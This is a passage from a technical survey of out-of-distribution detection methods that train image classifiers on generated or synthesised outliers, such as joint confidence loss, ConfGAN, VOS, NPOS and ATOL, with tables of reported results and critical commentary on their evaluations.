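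For their main experiments, Lee and colleagues trained a 13-layer version of the image network VGGNet as the classifier. The table gives the percentage of OOD images the classifier detected while accepting 95% of ID images. The last column shows results with an optional term that makes the generated images more varied by penalising the squared cosine similarity between pairs of them.

| Training data | OOD images | Ordinary training | Joint loss | Joint loss with variety term |
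|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7 | 25.4 | 13.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 13.6 | 35.0 | 44.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0 | 39.1 | 49.1 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4 | 90.1 | 92.3 |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 49.0 | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3 | 98.9 | 100.0 |

On LSUN, the joint loss raised the detection rate from 14.0% to 39.1% for the CIFAR-10 classifier and from 46.3% to 98.9% for the SVHN classifier. Classification accuracy hardly changed on SVHN and rose from 80.1% to 81.4% on CIFAR-10. The joint loss always did better than a standard GAN trained beforehand to imitate the training data. That GAN still supplied useful outliers in many cases, probably because its imitations were imperfect.

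These rates are probably higher than a system in use would achieve. Lee and colleagues tuned the settings on 1,000 images from each test distribution, which such a system would not have. They chose among 126 combinations of 21 $\beta$ values, two batch sizes and three learning rates, whereas ordinary training has no $\beta$ and so only six combinations. One of the $\beta$ values was zero, which removes the penalty, so the tuning could fall back on ordinary training wherever the generated images did harm. They also report the best test result for each method. The LSUN and TinyImageNet images are shrunken photographs and may contain the resizing speckle described earlier.

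The AUROC figures in the same paper are hard to trust. For the ordinary SVHN classifier on LSUN, Lee and colleagues report an AUROC of 61.8%, a detection rate of 46.3% and an accuracy of 78.2% at the best threshold. These numbers are consistent only if about a third of the LSUN images received higher confidence than almost every SVHN image. An error in the AUROC calculation seems more likely, perhaps in how it handled images tied at a confidence of 1. Their other network, AlexNet, had a similar detection rate of 44.6% but an AUROC of 89.8%.

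*UQGAN* (Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann, 2022) retested the joint loss with its recommended settings and chose the final network by its accuracy on ID images. With five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as training data, the joint loss reached an AUROC of 73.3%, compared with 72.5% for ordinary training. AUROC rose by one point with half of the CIFAR-100 classes and fell by 1.5 points with half of the TinyImageNet classes. Hendrycks and colleagues also compared the method with training on real outliers.

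The joint loss did better on objects cropped from driving scenes. Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, trained a classifier of cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians from KITTI, a driving dataset, and used ImageNet photographs as the OOD test set. Joint training was unstable until they redesigned both the generator and the discriminator. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve with ID as the positive class, which is high when the detector accepts most ID inputs and few OOD ones. The joint loss raised this area from 62.1% to 79.0%, while classification accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.3%. Changing the detector's score helped more. The new score was the cosine similarity between an input's logits and the average logits of its predicted class. With it, the ordinary classifier reached 81.3% without a GAN, and the jointly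 trained one reached 89.9%.

### Gaps in the boundary

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the generator produces boundary samples. When they trained it on points from two Gaussian clusters, its samples fell around the edges of the clusters, whereas an ordinary GAN's samples filled the middle.

Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that this test was too easy. Lee and colleagues first trained the classifier on outliers drawn from a square around the clusters, then kept it fixed while the generator learned. The classifier was therefore already unsure where it should be, and the generator only had to find those regions. In practice, anyone with such outliers would not need a generator.

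The objection applies less to a second test, on handwritten digits, because Lee and colleagues prepared the classifier with Gaussian noise, which anyone can make. But the generator in that test still produced some images that looked like digits. Zhao and colleagues raise this as a general problem with the method, because samples at the border of the training distribution may not be OOD.

Vernekar and colleagues repeated the two-dimensional test without the preparation, training all three networks together. After much tuning, the generator placed its points near the data. However, the points left much of the boundary uncovered and varied too little to improve detection. The researchers attribute this to the loss, which rewards uncertain predictions but does not require the samples to surround the data.

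An ordinary classifier's pattern of confidence may explain the gaps. With two clusters side by side, its confidence is low between them and high on their outer sides. A generator trained for low divergence would therefore tend to produce samples in the middle, where the classifier already behaves well, and few on the outer sides, where it needs correcting. The variety term's mixed results on CIFAR-10 suggest that coverage matters for photographs too, and that making samples differ from each other does not ensure good coverage.

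Vernekar and colleagues also doubt that covering the boundary would be enough. They trained a network with outliers placed by hand close to two clusters, then tested it on the whole square from −50 to 50. It was highly confident on many distant points. This is unsurprising given Hein and colleagues' theorem, but it conflicts with Lee and colleagues' result on the smaller square. The results may differ because Lee and colleagues spread their outliers throughout the square, including well away from the clusters.

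To fix this, Vernekar and colleagues add a "reject" class and train the classifier to assign the outliers to it. In each linear region that extends to infinity, one class eventually dominates. If the outliers surround the data, that class could be the reject class in all of these regions, and high confidence far from the data would then be correct. They cannot guarantee this, but it happened in their experiment. When they scattered the training outliers over the whole square, both approaches worked.

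Lee and colleagues had tried an extra class on CIFAR-10 and found it worse than the divergence penalty, detecting none of the LSUN images compared with 10.5%. Vernekar and colleagues suggest that the generated outliers may have covered the boundary poorly, but the outliers in that experiment were real images of house numbers. Poor coverage could still explain the result, because house numbers are unlikely to surround photographs of animals and vehicles.

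### Making outliers with an autoencoder

The same group then replaced the GAN with a generator that starts from every training image, so that it cannot miss large parts of the data. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) uses a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers (a latent code), and its decoder rebuilds the image from the code and a class label. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixel values, but its code has only eight numbers. The method assumes that real images lie close to a thin, curved surface in pixel space, and that the decoder traces that surface as the code varies.

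The first kind of outlier lies just off the surface. If the data were points on a circle, moving along the circle would give another plausible point, while moving along a radius would leave the data. For images, the matrix of derivatives of the decoder's output with respect to the code gives the eight directions along the surface. The other 776 directions are perpendicular to it. The program picks a random unit vector $v$ from these and computes

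$$\tilde{x}=x+s\,v,$$

with a random step $s$ between 0.1 and 1.

The second kind of outlier lies on the surface but at the edge of a class. The program fits a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to the codes of each class, then draws new codes uniformly from the ellipsoid

$$(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)=r^2.$$

It sets $r$ so that 95% of the training codes lie inside, and decodes the new codes into images. The first kind mostly changes the background of an image, and the second changes the object. The classifier then learns to assign both kinds to an extra class.

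Vernekar and colleagues compared this with the joint confidence loss on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Training data | OOD images | Ordinary classifier | Joint loss | Autoencoder outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Clothing | 99.5 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| Digits | Handwritten letters | 93.6 | 93.0 | 99.6 |
| Digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 | 94.2 | 92.9 | 93.8 |
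| Clothing | Digits | 70.6 | 67.0 | 98.7 |
| Clothing, five classes | Clothing, other five | 80.1 | 89.5 | 92.5 |

Training on the autoencoder's outliers gave better detection than training on the GAN's in every row, and in four of the five rows the GAN's outliers gave worse detection than ordinary training. Accuracy fell only from 99.0% to 98.9% on the digits and from 91.9% to 91.2% on the clothing. Both training sets contain small greyscale images, and Vernekar and colleagues left colour photographs for later work.

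The 99.6% AUROC on letters is suspiciously high. A handwritten O can look just like a zero, and an I like a one, and a detector that could not distinguish those two letters from digits could not exceed about 96%. The detector may have learned to recognise differences in how the two collections were prepared. Training on the first kind of outlier would encourage this, since a step of length 1 spread over 784 pixels changes a typical pixel by less than 4% of the brightness range. The classifier therefore learns to reject images that are still the same digit with faint noise. Consistent with this explanation, the method gained nothing over ordinary training when the OOD images were digits from the same collection. But it gained 12.4 points on the held-out clothing classes, which also came from the same collection as the training images.

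### Generating confident mistakes

Boundary samples help only indirectly, by making the classifier unsure near the data in the hope that this spreads outwards. Sricharan and Srivastava (2018), in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, ask the generator for the mistakes themselves. Their method, ConfGAN, keeps the networks of the joint confidence loss and reverses the generator's target. The generator now maximises

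$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\theta(\cdot\mid G(z))\,\|\,U\big)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log(1-D(G(z)))\big].$$

The first term rewards the generator for images that the classifier labels with high confidence. The second rewards it for images that the discriminator identifies as fake, so the generator is no longer trained to fool the discriminator. The classifier is still trained to give low-confidence predictions on the generator's images.

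The order of the two distributions in the divergence is also reversed. With the prediction first, the divergence equals $\log K-H(x)$, where $H(x)$ is the entropy of the prediction. This is FIG's unnormalised density $G(x)$ with its constant $c$ at the smallest allowed value. ConfGAN trains a network to maximise, on average, the same density that Zhao and colleagues aimed to sample from.

To update the classifier itself, Sricharan and Srivastava keep Lee and colleagues' version of the KL divergence, with the uniform distribution first, because it has stronger gradients. This version suits outliers that the classifier labels confidently better than FIG's entropy penalty does, unless some of them are actually in-distribution.

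The two methods differ in how they avoid generating ID samples. FIG relies on its random starting points, whereas ConfGAN's discriminator discourages images that resemble the training data, which helps if the generator would otherwise produce recognisable dogs. This protection stops mattering once an image is obviously fake, because $\log(1-D)$ cannot rise above zero. The generator is then optimised only for confidence, and nothing keeps its images near the data.

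ConfGAN's generator could meet its objective by repeatedly producing a single image that the classifier gets wrong with full confidence. The classifier would then become less confident about that image, and the generator would have to find another. FIG avoids this by starting each search from new noise.

In an experiment on handwritten characters, Lee and colleagues' generator produced complete characters, while ConfGAN produced well-defined fragments. Such fragments could resemble unfamiliar but realistic images more closely than FIG's static does. When the OOD test set was pictures of clothing, ConfGAN performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on such pictures as outliers. On CIFAR-10, ConfGAN's AUROC over three OOD datasets averaged about 12% higher than that of Lee and colleagues' method.

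That comparison favours confident mistakes over boundary samples, but Sricharan and Srivastava took their evaluation metrics from Lee and colleagues, whose AUROC figures look unreliable. Zhao and colleagues did not test ConfGAN, so it is unclear whether a trained generator finds more useful mistakes than FIG's search.

### Smaller targets for the generator

A GAN has an easier job if it doesn't have to produce whole images. Several later methods train it on latent codes or on features, the numbers that a network computes from an image just before its last layer. (*GOOD*, a more recent method, keeps whole images and uses the classifier to steer a diffusion model instead of training a GAN, as *GOOD* (2025) describes.)

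UQGAN, by Oberdiek and colleagues, surrounds each class separately with generated samples. Its generator takes noise and a class label and produces a latent code, which a pretrained autoencoder decodes into an image. The classifier has a separate yes-or-no output for each class, and a sample generated for "cat" trains only the cat output toward "no". A sample that happens to show a dog is therefore harmless, whereas the joint confidence loss would lower the classifier's confidence on dogs. An extra term spreads the samples in different directions around the training codes, which directly addresses the coverage problem. On two-dimensional data, the samples surrounded each class without any preparation of the generator.

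Trained on five CIFAR-10 classes, UQGAN reached an AUROC of 86.5%, compared with 73.3% for the joint confidence loss. GEN, an earlier GAN that also works on latent codes but does not separate the classes, reached 86.0%, so most of the improvement may come from the latent codes. Fewer than a tenth of the OOD images came from the other five CIFAR-10 classes, so these scores mainly reflect performance on far OOD inputs such as house numbers and clothing.

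*Out-of-distribution Detection with Boundary Aware Learning* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues) leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a GAN on its features. Training starts with easy outliers, which are random points from the range that the real features span. To make harder ones, the generator imitates the features of real images, and a gradient step then moves each imitation in the direction that lowers the discriminator's score. The discriminator also learns to reject real features paired with the wrong label. At test time, the detector multiplies the classifier's confidence by the discriminator's estimate that the features belong to the predicted class.

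With CIFAR-10 as training data and TinyImageNet as the test, this reduced FPR95, here the share of outliers missed, from 41.1% to 5.0%. A plain GAN on the same features reduced it to 17.9%. Pei and colleagues tested a main setting of the method on the same pair of datasets, so the last few points of improvement may be optimistic. The method also leaves the classifier's features unchanged, so if the classifier maps a patch of static to nearly the same features as a dog, the discriminator cannot separate them, whereas FIG can change the features.

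The adversarially trained discriminator (ATD) is designed to resist deliberate attacks on the detector. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues altered test images by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel, so that the detector would mistake OOD images for ID images and vice versa. Nearly all earlier detectors then did worse than chance. ATD builds on OpenGAN, which uses a GAN's discriminator as the detector. ATD takes features from a network trained to resist such attacks, and a generator produces artificial features as outliers. The discriminator trains on these artificial features and on attacked versions of real ID images and of food photographs, which serve as real outliers.

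With CIFAR-10 as training data and attacks on both ID and OOD test images, ATD reached an AUROC of 69.3%, while the best earlier method reached 41.5%. Without attacks, ATD reached 94.3%. The attack-resistant features are essential, since replacing them with ordinary ones reduced the AUROC under attack from 69.3% to 2.9%. The generator's contribution is less certain because Azizmalayeri and colleagues kept it in every version they compared in their main ablation. The real food photographs may therefore account for part of the gain.

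## Sampling low-density outliers, and handling samples that are not outliers

A generator that wasn't trained against the classifier, or a simple statistical model of the classifier's features, can also supply outliers by producing samples that are very unlikely under the training distribution. Training on these low-density samples usually improves detection, though random noise often achieves much of the same gain. But a low-density sample can still belong to a known class. ATOL tries to make such samples harmless, while SIO uses a generator to make more ID images.

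### Unlikely images from an unmodified generator

Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2022), in *On Outlier Exposure with Generative Models*, sample from the low-density regions of an existing generator and use the samples for outlier exposure. They do not change the generator's weights, so they can use a pre-trained one. One of their generators is BigGAN, which turns a class label and a vector of random numbers into an image.

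BigGAN normally draws those numbers from a Gaussian with variance 1. Drawing them from a wider Gaussian gives the generator inputs that it almost never received in training. With 128 random numbers, for example, the vector usually has a length of about 11.3 and is rarely longer than 14. Doubling the variance raises the usual length to about 16. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.goe*, part of a software library for OOD detection, provides 50,000 such images from a BigGAN trained on CIFAR-100, with the spread $\sigma$ set to either 50 (the default) or 2. An unusual vector can still produce an ordinary image, because a generator can map very different vectors to similar images.

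The approach also works on text. A language model generates text by repeatedly drawing the next word according to a set of probabilities, and one way to get unlikely text is to make those probabilities more even. If three words have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, taking square roots and rescaling gives 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The rarest word then comes up seven times as often, and unlikely words accumulate over a whole sentence. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) instead use large language models to generate outliers for text classifiers such as toxicity detectors and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training.

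Kirchheim and Ortmeier compared their outliers with uniform noise and say that theirs "tend to" make a classifier more robust, which suggests an advantage with exceptions. A follow-up from the same group has more detailed figures. Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned CIFAR classifiers on about 10,000 BigGAN images drawn at a variance of 2. They also tried moving each outlier one step down the classifier's energy,

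$$\hat{x}=x-\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_xE(x)\big),$$

with the same energy as JEM and $\epsilon=0.5$. This closely resembles one step of FIG's search, starting from a generated picture instead of static. As a control, they added Gaussian noise to the outliers. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over eight test sets.

| Training | CIFAR-10, confidence | CIFAR-10, energy | CIFAR-100, confidence | CIFAR-100, energy |
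|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4 | 86.9 | 79.2 | 81.8 |
| Generated outliers | 94.4 | 93.8 | 81.7 | 84.4 |
| Generated outliers with added noise | 94.7 | 96.6 | 84.5 | 91.1 |
| Generated outliers moved down the energy | 95.1 | 96.8 | 86.1 | 93.7 |

Plain generated outliers helped in every column, but the ordinary classifier did better with detectors based on its features, at 95.6% on CIFAR-10 and 90.1% on CIFAR-100. For the energy detector, adding random noise instead gave most of the gradient step's improvement, 2.8 of the 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.7 of the 9.3 on CIFAR-100. Two of the eight test sets are pure noise and two more are resized photographs, which may contain speckle, so outliers with added noise had an advantage. Stronger attacks with several gradient steps always did worse than the single step.

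### Unlikely points in the classifier's features

Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), by Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, avoids generating images at all. It samples outliers among the classifier's features. There are far fewer features than pixels, and the classifier has already arranged them by class. VOS assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian, and it trains like this:

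1. Keep the features of up to 1,000 recent examples of each class.
2. Compute the mean $\mu_k$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes together.
3. Draw 10,000 points from each class's Gaussian and keep only the least likely one.
4. Run these points through the classifier's last layer to get their logits, and compute an energy from the logits.
5. Train a small extra network to tell real examples from outliers by their energy, and update the classifier with it.

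The likelihood of a point $v$ depends only on its squared distance from the mean, scaled by the covariance:

$$d^2(v)=(v-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu_k).$$

Suppose there are only two features, and cats have a mean of (2, 0), a variance of 1 in the first feature and 0.25 in the second, and no correlation between the two. The table compares three draws.

| Draw | Ordinary distance from the mean | $d^2$ | Density |
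|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 0.2) | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.259 |
| (4, 0) | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.043 |
| (2.5, 1.5) | 1.58 | 9.25 | 0.003 |

VOS would keep (2.5, 1.5) because, although it is closer to the mean than (4, 0) is, it differs from the mean in a direction in which cats rarely vary. Suppose also that the last layer computes a cat logit of $2v_1$ and a dog logit of $-2v_1$. The average cat then gets logits of 4 and −4, with a confidence of 99.97%, and the outlier gets 5 and −5, with a confidence of 99.995%. The classifier is more confident about the outlier than about the average cat, which is the kind of mistake VOS is meant to correct.

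Energy alone can't correct it on every side of the class, however. The outlier's energy is −5.0, below the average cat's −4.0, whereas the mirror-image outlier at (1.5, −1.5) has an energy of −3.0. Changing the last layer cannot raise both above the average cat, because the energy is a concave function of the features and so cannot be higher at both ends of a line than in the middle. Du and colleagues' extra network can get around this by treating a middle band of energies as familiar, and training also moves the features themselves. (The paper's simplest version of the loss counts correct energies as errors, but the smooth version used for training has the right signs.)

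The number of features also affects how extreme the outliers are. With two features, the least likely of 10,000 draws lies about 3.4 times as far from the mean as an average draw, measured by $d$. With 1,024 features, it lies only about 8% further out, because nearly all draws are at a similar distance from the mean. If the Gaussian is accurate, VOS outliers for a large network are therefore barely outside the class.

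Du and colleagues mainly tested VOS on object detection, in which a network finds the objects in a photograph and labels each one. They trained on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and tested OOD detection on COCO photographs containing none of those classes. The table compares the sources of outliers.

| Outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GAN images | 83.7 |
| Blends of training images, best version | 64.0 |
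| Real features with added noise, best version | 68.0 |
| Background regions of the photographs, best version | 77.3 |
| Gaussian noise in place of features | 86.0 |
| VOS | 88.7 |

The energy detector without outlier training scored 83.7%, so Gaussian noise gave nearly half the gain that VOS did. Choosing unlikely draws still seems to matter, since keeping the ten least likely points per class instead of one lowered AUROC from 83.4% to 74.3% on a separate validation set. On CIFAR-10, VOS raised average AUROC from 91.9% to 94.1% with one network and from 94.5% to 95.3% with another.

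Another group found smaller gains when it retested VOS with the networks and test sets of the OpenOOD benchmark (Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2023, *SIO*). On near OOD images, VOS scored 87.4% for CIFAR-10 and 80.1% for CIFAR-100, compared with 86.2% and 80.2% for the energy detector without outliers. On far OOD images, the two methods scored within half a point of each other.

### Dropping the Gaussian

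A Gaussian can describe a class poorly. If "dog" features form two clumps, one for close-ups and one for distant dogs, a single Gaussian is densest in the empty space between them, so VOS would never pick an outlier there. *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (NPOS; Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023) replaces the Gaussian with distances between neighbours. NPOS scales every feature vector to length 1, measures its distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and takes the vectors with the largest distances as boundary points. It then makes several copies of each boundary point, adds Gaussian noise to them, and keeps the copy furthest from its own $k$-th nearest neighbour.

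For example, suppose there is a single feature, $k=2$, and the training values are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 (leaving out the scaling). The value 1.0 is 0.8 from its second-nearest neighbour, and the others are at most 0.2 from theirs, so 1.0 is the boundary point. If adding noise to 1.0 gives 0.85 and 1.2, these are 0.55 and 0.9 from their second-nearest training values, so NPOS keeps 1.2.

Tao and colleagues derive this from rejection sampling, which would add noise to random training features and accept only the results with a low estimated density. Most attempts would start in a high-density region and be rejected, so starting at the boundary saves computation. They also change two other parts of VOS. Their extra network takes features as input instead of the energy, which removes the restriction that the energy imposes. Their classification loss pulls each example's features towards a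 reference vector for its class, which makes the classes more compact.

The main experiments fine-tuned CLIP, a network already trained on images and their captions, to classify either 100 or all 1,000 ImageNet classes. FPR95 is the share of outliers missed. "VOS+" is VOS with the loss for compact classes. The results are percentages averaged over four test sets.

| Method | 100 classes, FPR95 | 100 classes, AUROC | 1,000 classes, FPR95 | 1,000 classes, AUROC |
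|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, confidence | 41.9 | 93.0 | 67.3 | 80.6 |
| No outliers, nearest neighbours | 17.9 | 95.2 | 42.2 | 91.0 |
| VOS | 19.2 | 95.7 | 43.2 | 90.9 |
| VOS+ | 15.1 | 96.8 | 41.3 | 91.2 |
| NPOS | 5.8 | 98.7 | 37.9 | 91.2 |

Tao and colleagues credit the outliers with the drop from 41.9% to 5.8%, but the detector in the second row reached 17.9% without outliers. VOS+ is a fairer comparison, and NPOS still clearly beats it on 100 classes. Both parts of NPOS seem necessary there, since NPOS with an ordinary classification loss missed 17.9% of outliers. On 1,000 classes, NPOS and VOS+ had the same AUROC to one decimal place. NPOS was better on plants and animals and on textures, and worse on both collections of scenes.

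*Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes HamOS, which aims for more varied outliers than noise around fixed boundary points can give. HamOS runs Markov chains, sequences of samples that each start from the one before, through the feature space. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats a sample as a ball on a landscape whose height is the energy. It gives the ball a random push, simulates its path for a number of steps, and accepts the end point with probability

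$$\min\big(1,\;e^{H_{\text{old}}-H_{\text{new}}}\big),$$

where $H$ is the height plus the energy of motion. An accurate simulation barely changes $H$. If $H$ rises by 0.02, the sampler accepts the move 98% of the time. The chain can therefore travel a long way between samples without wasting many of them. HamOS needs only ID data, and the paper reports better detection than earlier methods of synthesising outliers.

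*GOLD* (2025) applies a related idea to graphs, such as a network of research papers linked by citations, for which no large pre-trained generator exists. A graph neural network computes features for each node, and a small generator learns to imitate them. The classifier and an OOD detector are then trained to classify the real nodes and to push the energies of real and imitated features apart. The two stages alternate. The imitations become outliers once the real features move away from them, even though the generator isn't trained to produce outliers. This works only while the imitations differ from the current real features, because a perfect imitation would be an ID sample.

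### When an outlier shows a known class

Any generator that learns from ID data can also produce samples that are not outliers. For example, a BigGAN trained on CIFAR can turn unusual noise into a recognisable horse. *OVOR* (2024), which uses NPOS for classifiers that learn new classes over time, warns that the generated outliers can lie among the training samples. NPOS keeps the most isolated of its candidates, so it returns a sample even when all the candidates fall in a crowded region. Zhao and colleagues suspected the same problem when more generated images made FIG's detection worse.

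A short calculation shows the damage. Suppose the classifier can't tell generated dogs from real ones, and the penalty on generated dogs has a total weight of $a$ for every real dog in training. With $K$ classes and the uniform target, the loss is smallest when dogs get a confidence of

$$p=\frac{1+a/K}{1+a}.$$

For ten classes this is 92% when $a=0.1$ and 70% when $a=0.5$. Real dogs then look more like outliers to a detector that uses confidence.

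Zheng, Wang and colleagues, in *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources* (2023), measured the effect by mixing real ID images into a set of real outliers. As the share of ID images rose from 0 to 75%, the share of outliers that a CIFAR-100 classifier missed rose from 35.7% to 64.2%. They argue that better selection of outliers won't fully solve the problem, because nobody has real OOD data to check the selection against.

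### ATOL: building a separate detection task

Zheng and colleagues' method, ATOL (auxiliary task-based OOD learning), generates both outliers and stand-ins for the known classes. The classifier learns to separate these two artificial groups, while another part of the loss makes it treat the stand-ins like real ID images. If both succeed, the artificial outliers also end up apart from the real ID images. The procedure has two stages, and the first prepares the generator and its inputs:

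1. Take a generator trained on ID data and adjust it so that inputs far apart give images far apart.
2. Assign each known class its own small Gaussian in the space of the generator's random inputs. The centres are random corners of a cube, with every coordinate at 5 or −5.
3. Draw inputs from these Gaussians, keep those where the combined density $M(z)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and turn them into images. These are the auxiliary ID images, labelled with the class of their Gaussian.
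4. Draw inputs uniformly from a large box, keep those where $M(z)\le\tau$, and turn them into images as well. These are the auxiliary OOD images.

An auxiliary image labelled "horse" need not look like a horse, because its Gaussian has an arbitrary position. The adjustment in step 1 maximises the correlation between two sets of distances. For a random pair of inputs $z_1$ and $z_2$, let $d_z$ be the distance between the inputs and $d_G$ the distance between their images, each minus its average over all pairs. The loss is

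$$\ell_{\text{reg}}=-\frac{\mathbb{E}[d_z\,d_G]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[d_z^2]\;\mathbb{E}[d_G^2]}}.$$

(The printed formula lacks the squares, which would make the denominator zero.)

In the second stage, the classifier trains for 10 passes on real images $x$ and both kinds of auxiliary image, $\hat{x}_{\text{ID}}$ and $\hat{x}_{\text{OOD}}$:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_\theta(\hat{y}\mid\hat{x}_{\text{ID}})\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{out}}(\hat{x}_{\text{OOD}})\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{\text{align}}(\hat{x}_{\text{ID}},\hat{y})\big].$$

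The last term compares the features of each auxiliary ID image with those of real images in the batch. This term is small when the auxiliary image is most similar to real images with the same label. Suppose an auxiliary "horse" has a similarity of 2 to a real horse, 1 to a truck and 0 to a bird. The real horse's share of the exponentials is $e^2/(e^2+e+1)$, or 67%, and the loss is $-\log 0.67=0.41$. Raising the similarity to the real horse to 4 lowers the loss to 0.07.

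### What the guarantee covers

Zheng and colleagues prove that the auxiliary outliers are "reliable", meaning that their features lie outside the range of real ID features. The proof needs three conditions:

- No image could be both an auxiliary ID and an auxiliary OOD image.
- The features of real and auxiliary ID images have approximately the same distribution.
- The classifier's loss on the auxiliary images is close to zero.

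The first and third conditions imply that the classifier's features separate the two auxiliary groups. Real ID images have the same features as auxiliary ID images under the second condition, so the features also separate real ID images from the auxiliary outliers.

Contamination can make the theorem's conditions impossible to meet. If an auxiliary OOD image is identical to a real photograph of a dog, the two have the same features and training cannot separate them. The theorem therefore assumes, but does not prove, that the classifier can tell the auxiliary outliers from real ID images. This may often be possible in practice, because images from a simple GAN contain flaws that a network can recognise. The conditions are also approximate, because a high correlation between distances does not rule out two distant inputs giving the same image. The theorem covers only the auxiliary outliers,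 not photographs of unfamiliar objects.

### ATOL's results and ablations

Zheng and colleagues compared ATOL with several of the earlier GAN methods, using the same generator and classifier network for all of them. The table gives average AUROC in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, confidence | 91.1 | 76.5 | 74.7 |
| Ordinary classifier, largest logit | 91.8 | 80.3 | 75.6 |
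| Joint confidence loss | 86.5 | 75.8 | 66.8 |
| ConfGAN | 93.0 | 77.7 | 77.0 |
| Vernekar and colleagues' outliers | 94.1 | 77.4 | 77.7 |
| ATOL | 97.1 | 87.2 | 85.8 |

ATOL leads by 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 and by about 8 on ImageNet. It uses the largest logit as its detector, but switching to confidence worsens its result by only about 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2 on ImageNet. In the same table, the joint confidence loss made detection worse than ordinary training on all three datasets, while ConfGAN, which generates confident mistakes, did better than the joint loss each time.

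Most of these CIFAR test sets are far OOD, and two are resized collections. The same researchers also ran the tests missing from the FIG experiments. With CIFAR-10 as training data, ATOL scored 91.2% on CIFAR-100 and 95.9% on a properly resized version of LSUN. A nearest-neighbour detector scored 89.9% on CIFAR-100, so ATOL's advantage on near OOD images is small. The researchers also describe ATOL as competitive with training on real outliers.

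To see which parts matter, they removed them one at a time.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full ATOL | 97.0 | 87.3 |
| Without the alignment term | 94.1 | 80.6 |
| Without the distance correlation | 90.4 | 74.0 |
| Without the threshold $\tau$ | 59.3 | 51.3 |

Without alignment, the CIFAR-100 classifier did hardly better than an ordinary one with the same detector, as the theory predicts. But alignment may also help simply because it pulls examples of the same class together, which makes classes more compact and easier to separate from anything else. In the same tests, a nearest-neighbour detector on a network trained with a similar loss but no outliers scored 96.4% on CIFAR-10 and 86.0% on CIFAR-100. Training on real images with alignment but no auxiliary outliers would show how much the outliers contribute.

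The collapse to near-chance detection in the last row is puzzling, because removing the threshold should change almost nothing. The threshold is supposed to keep uniform draws out of the Gaussians, but the Gaussians are tiny compared with the box. With 64 random inputs and the settings for CIFAR-10, fewer than one uniform draw in $10^{40}$ would land among the Gaussian draws. The collapse probably comes from some other difference in how that version drew its inputs.

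ATOL also works with an untrained generator, whose images are very unlikely to show a known class. That version scored 95.6% on CIFAR-10 and 83.3% on CIFAR-100, while using BigGAN raised the scores to 97.9% and 91.3%. Outliers that resemble real images are evidently worth the risk of contamination, at least with ATOL's protections. The untrained generator's good result on CIFAR-10 is also a reminder that meaningless patterns can work well as outliers on these test sets.

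### Generating more of the known classes

Zhang and colleagues' SIO makes a generator's tendency to produce known classes useful. It trains the classifier on synthetic ID images with their ordinary class labels, so an image of a dog is exactly what it needs. The loss is a weighted sum over real and synthetic images:

$$\min_\theta\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[L(x,y)\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{synthetic}}\big[L(\tilde{x},\tilde{y})\big].$$

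Here $L$ can be the loss of almost any existing method, including outlier exposure. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.8 by making a fifth of every batch synthetic. A GAN trained on the same CIFAR data generated a million synthetic images in advance, 20 times the number of real training images. The number of training steps stays the same, so longer training cannot explain the results.

They added the images to 18 detection methods. The table gives the average AUROC of those methods in per cent.

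| Training data | OOD test | Real images only | With synthetic ID images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 86.3 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 92.1 | 94.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 76.6 | 77.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 80.3 | 83.7 |

On CIFAR-10, near OOD detection improved for all 18 methods. VOS went from 87.4% to 89.6%, a larger gain than it had brought over the energy detector. Average classification accuracy also rose, from 95.1% to 95.6%, although Zhang and colleagues found that detection can improve even when accuracy doesn't.

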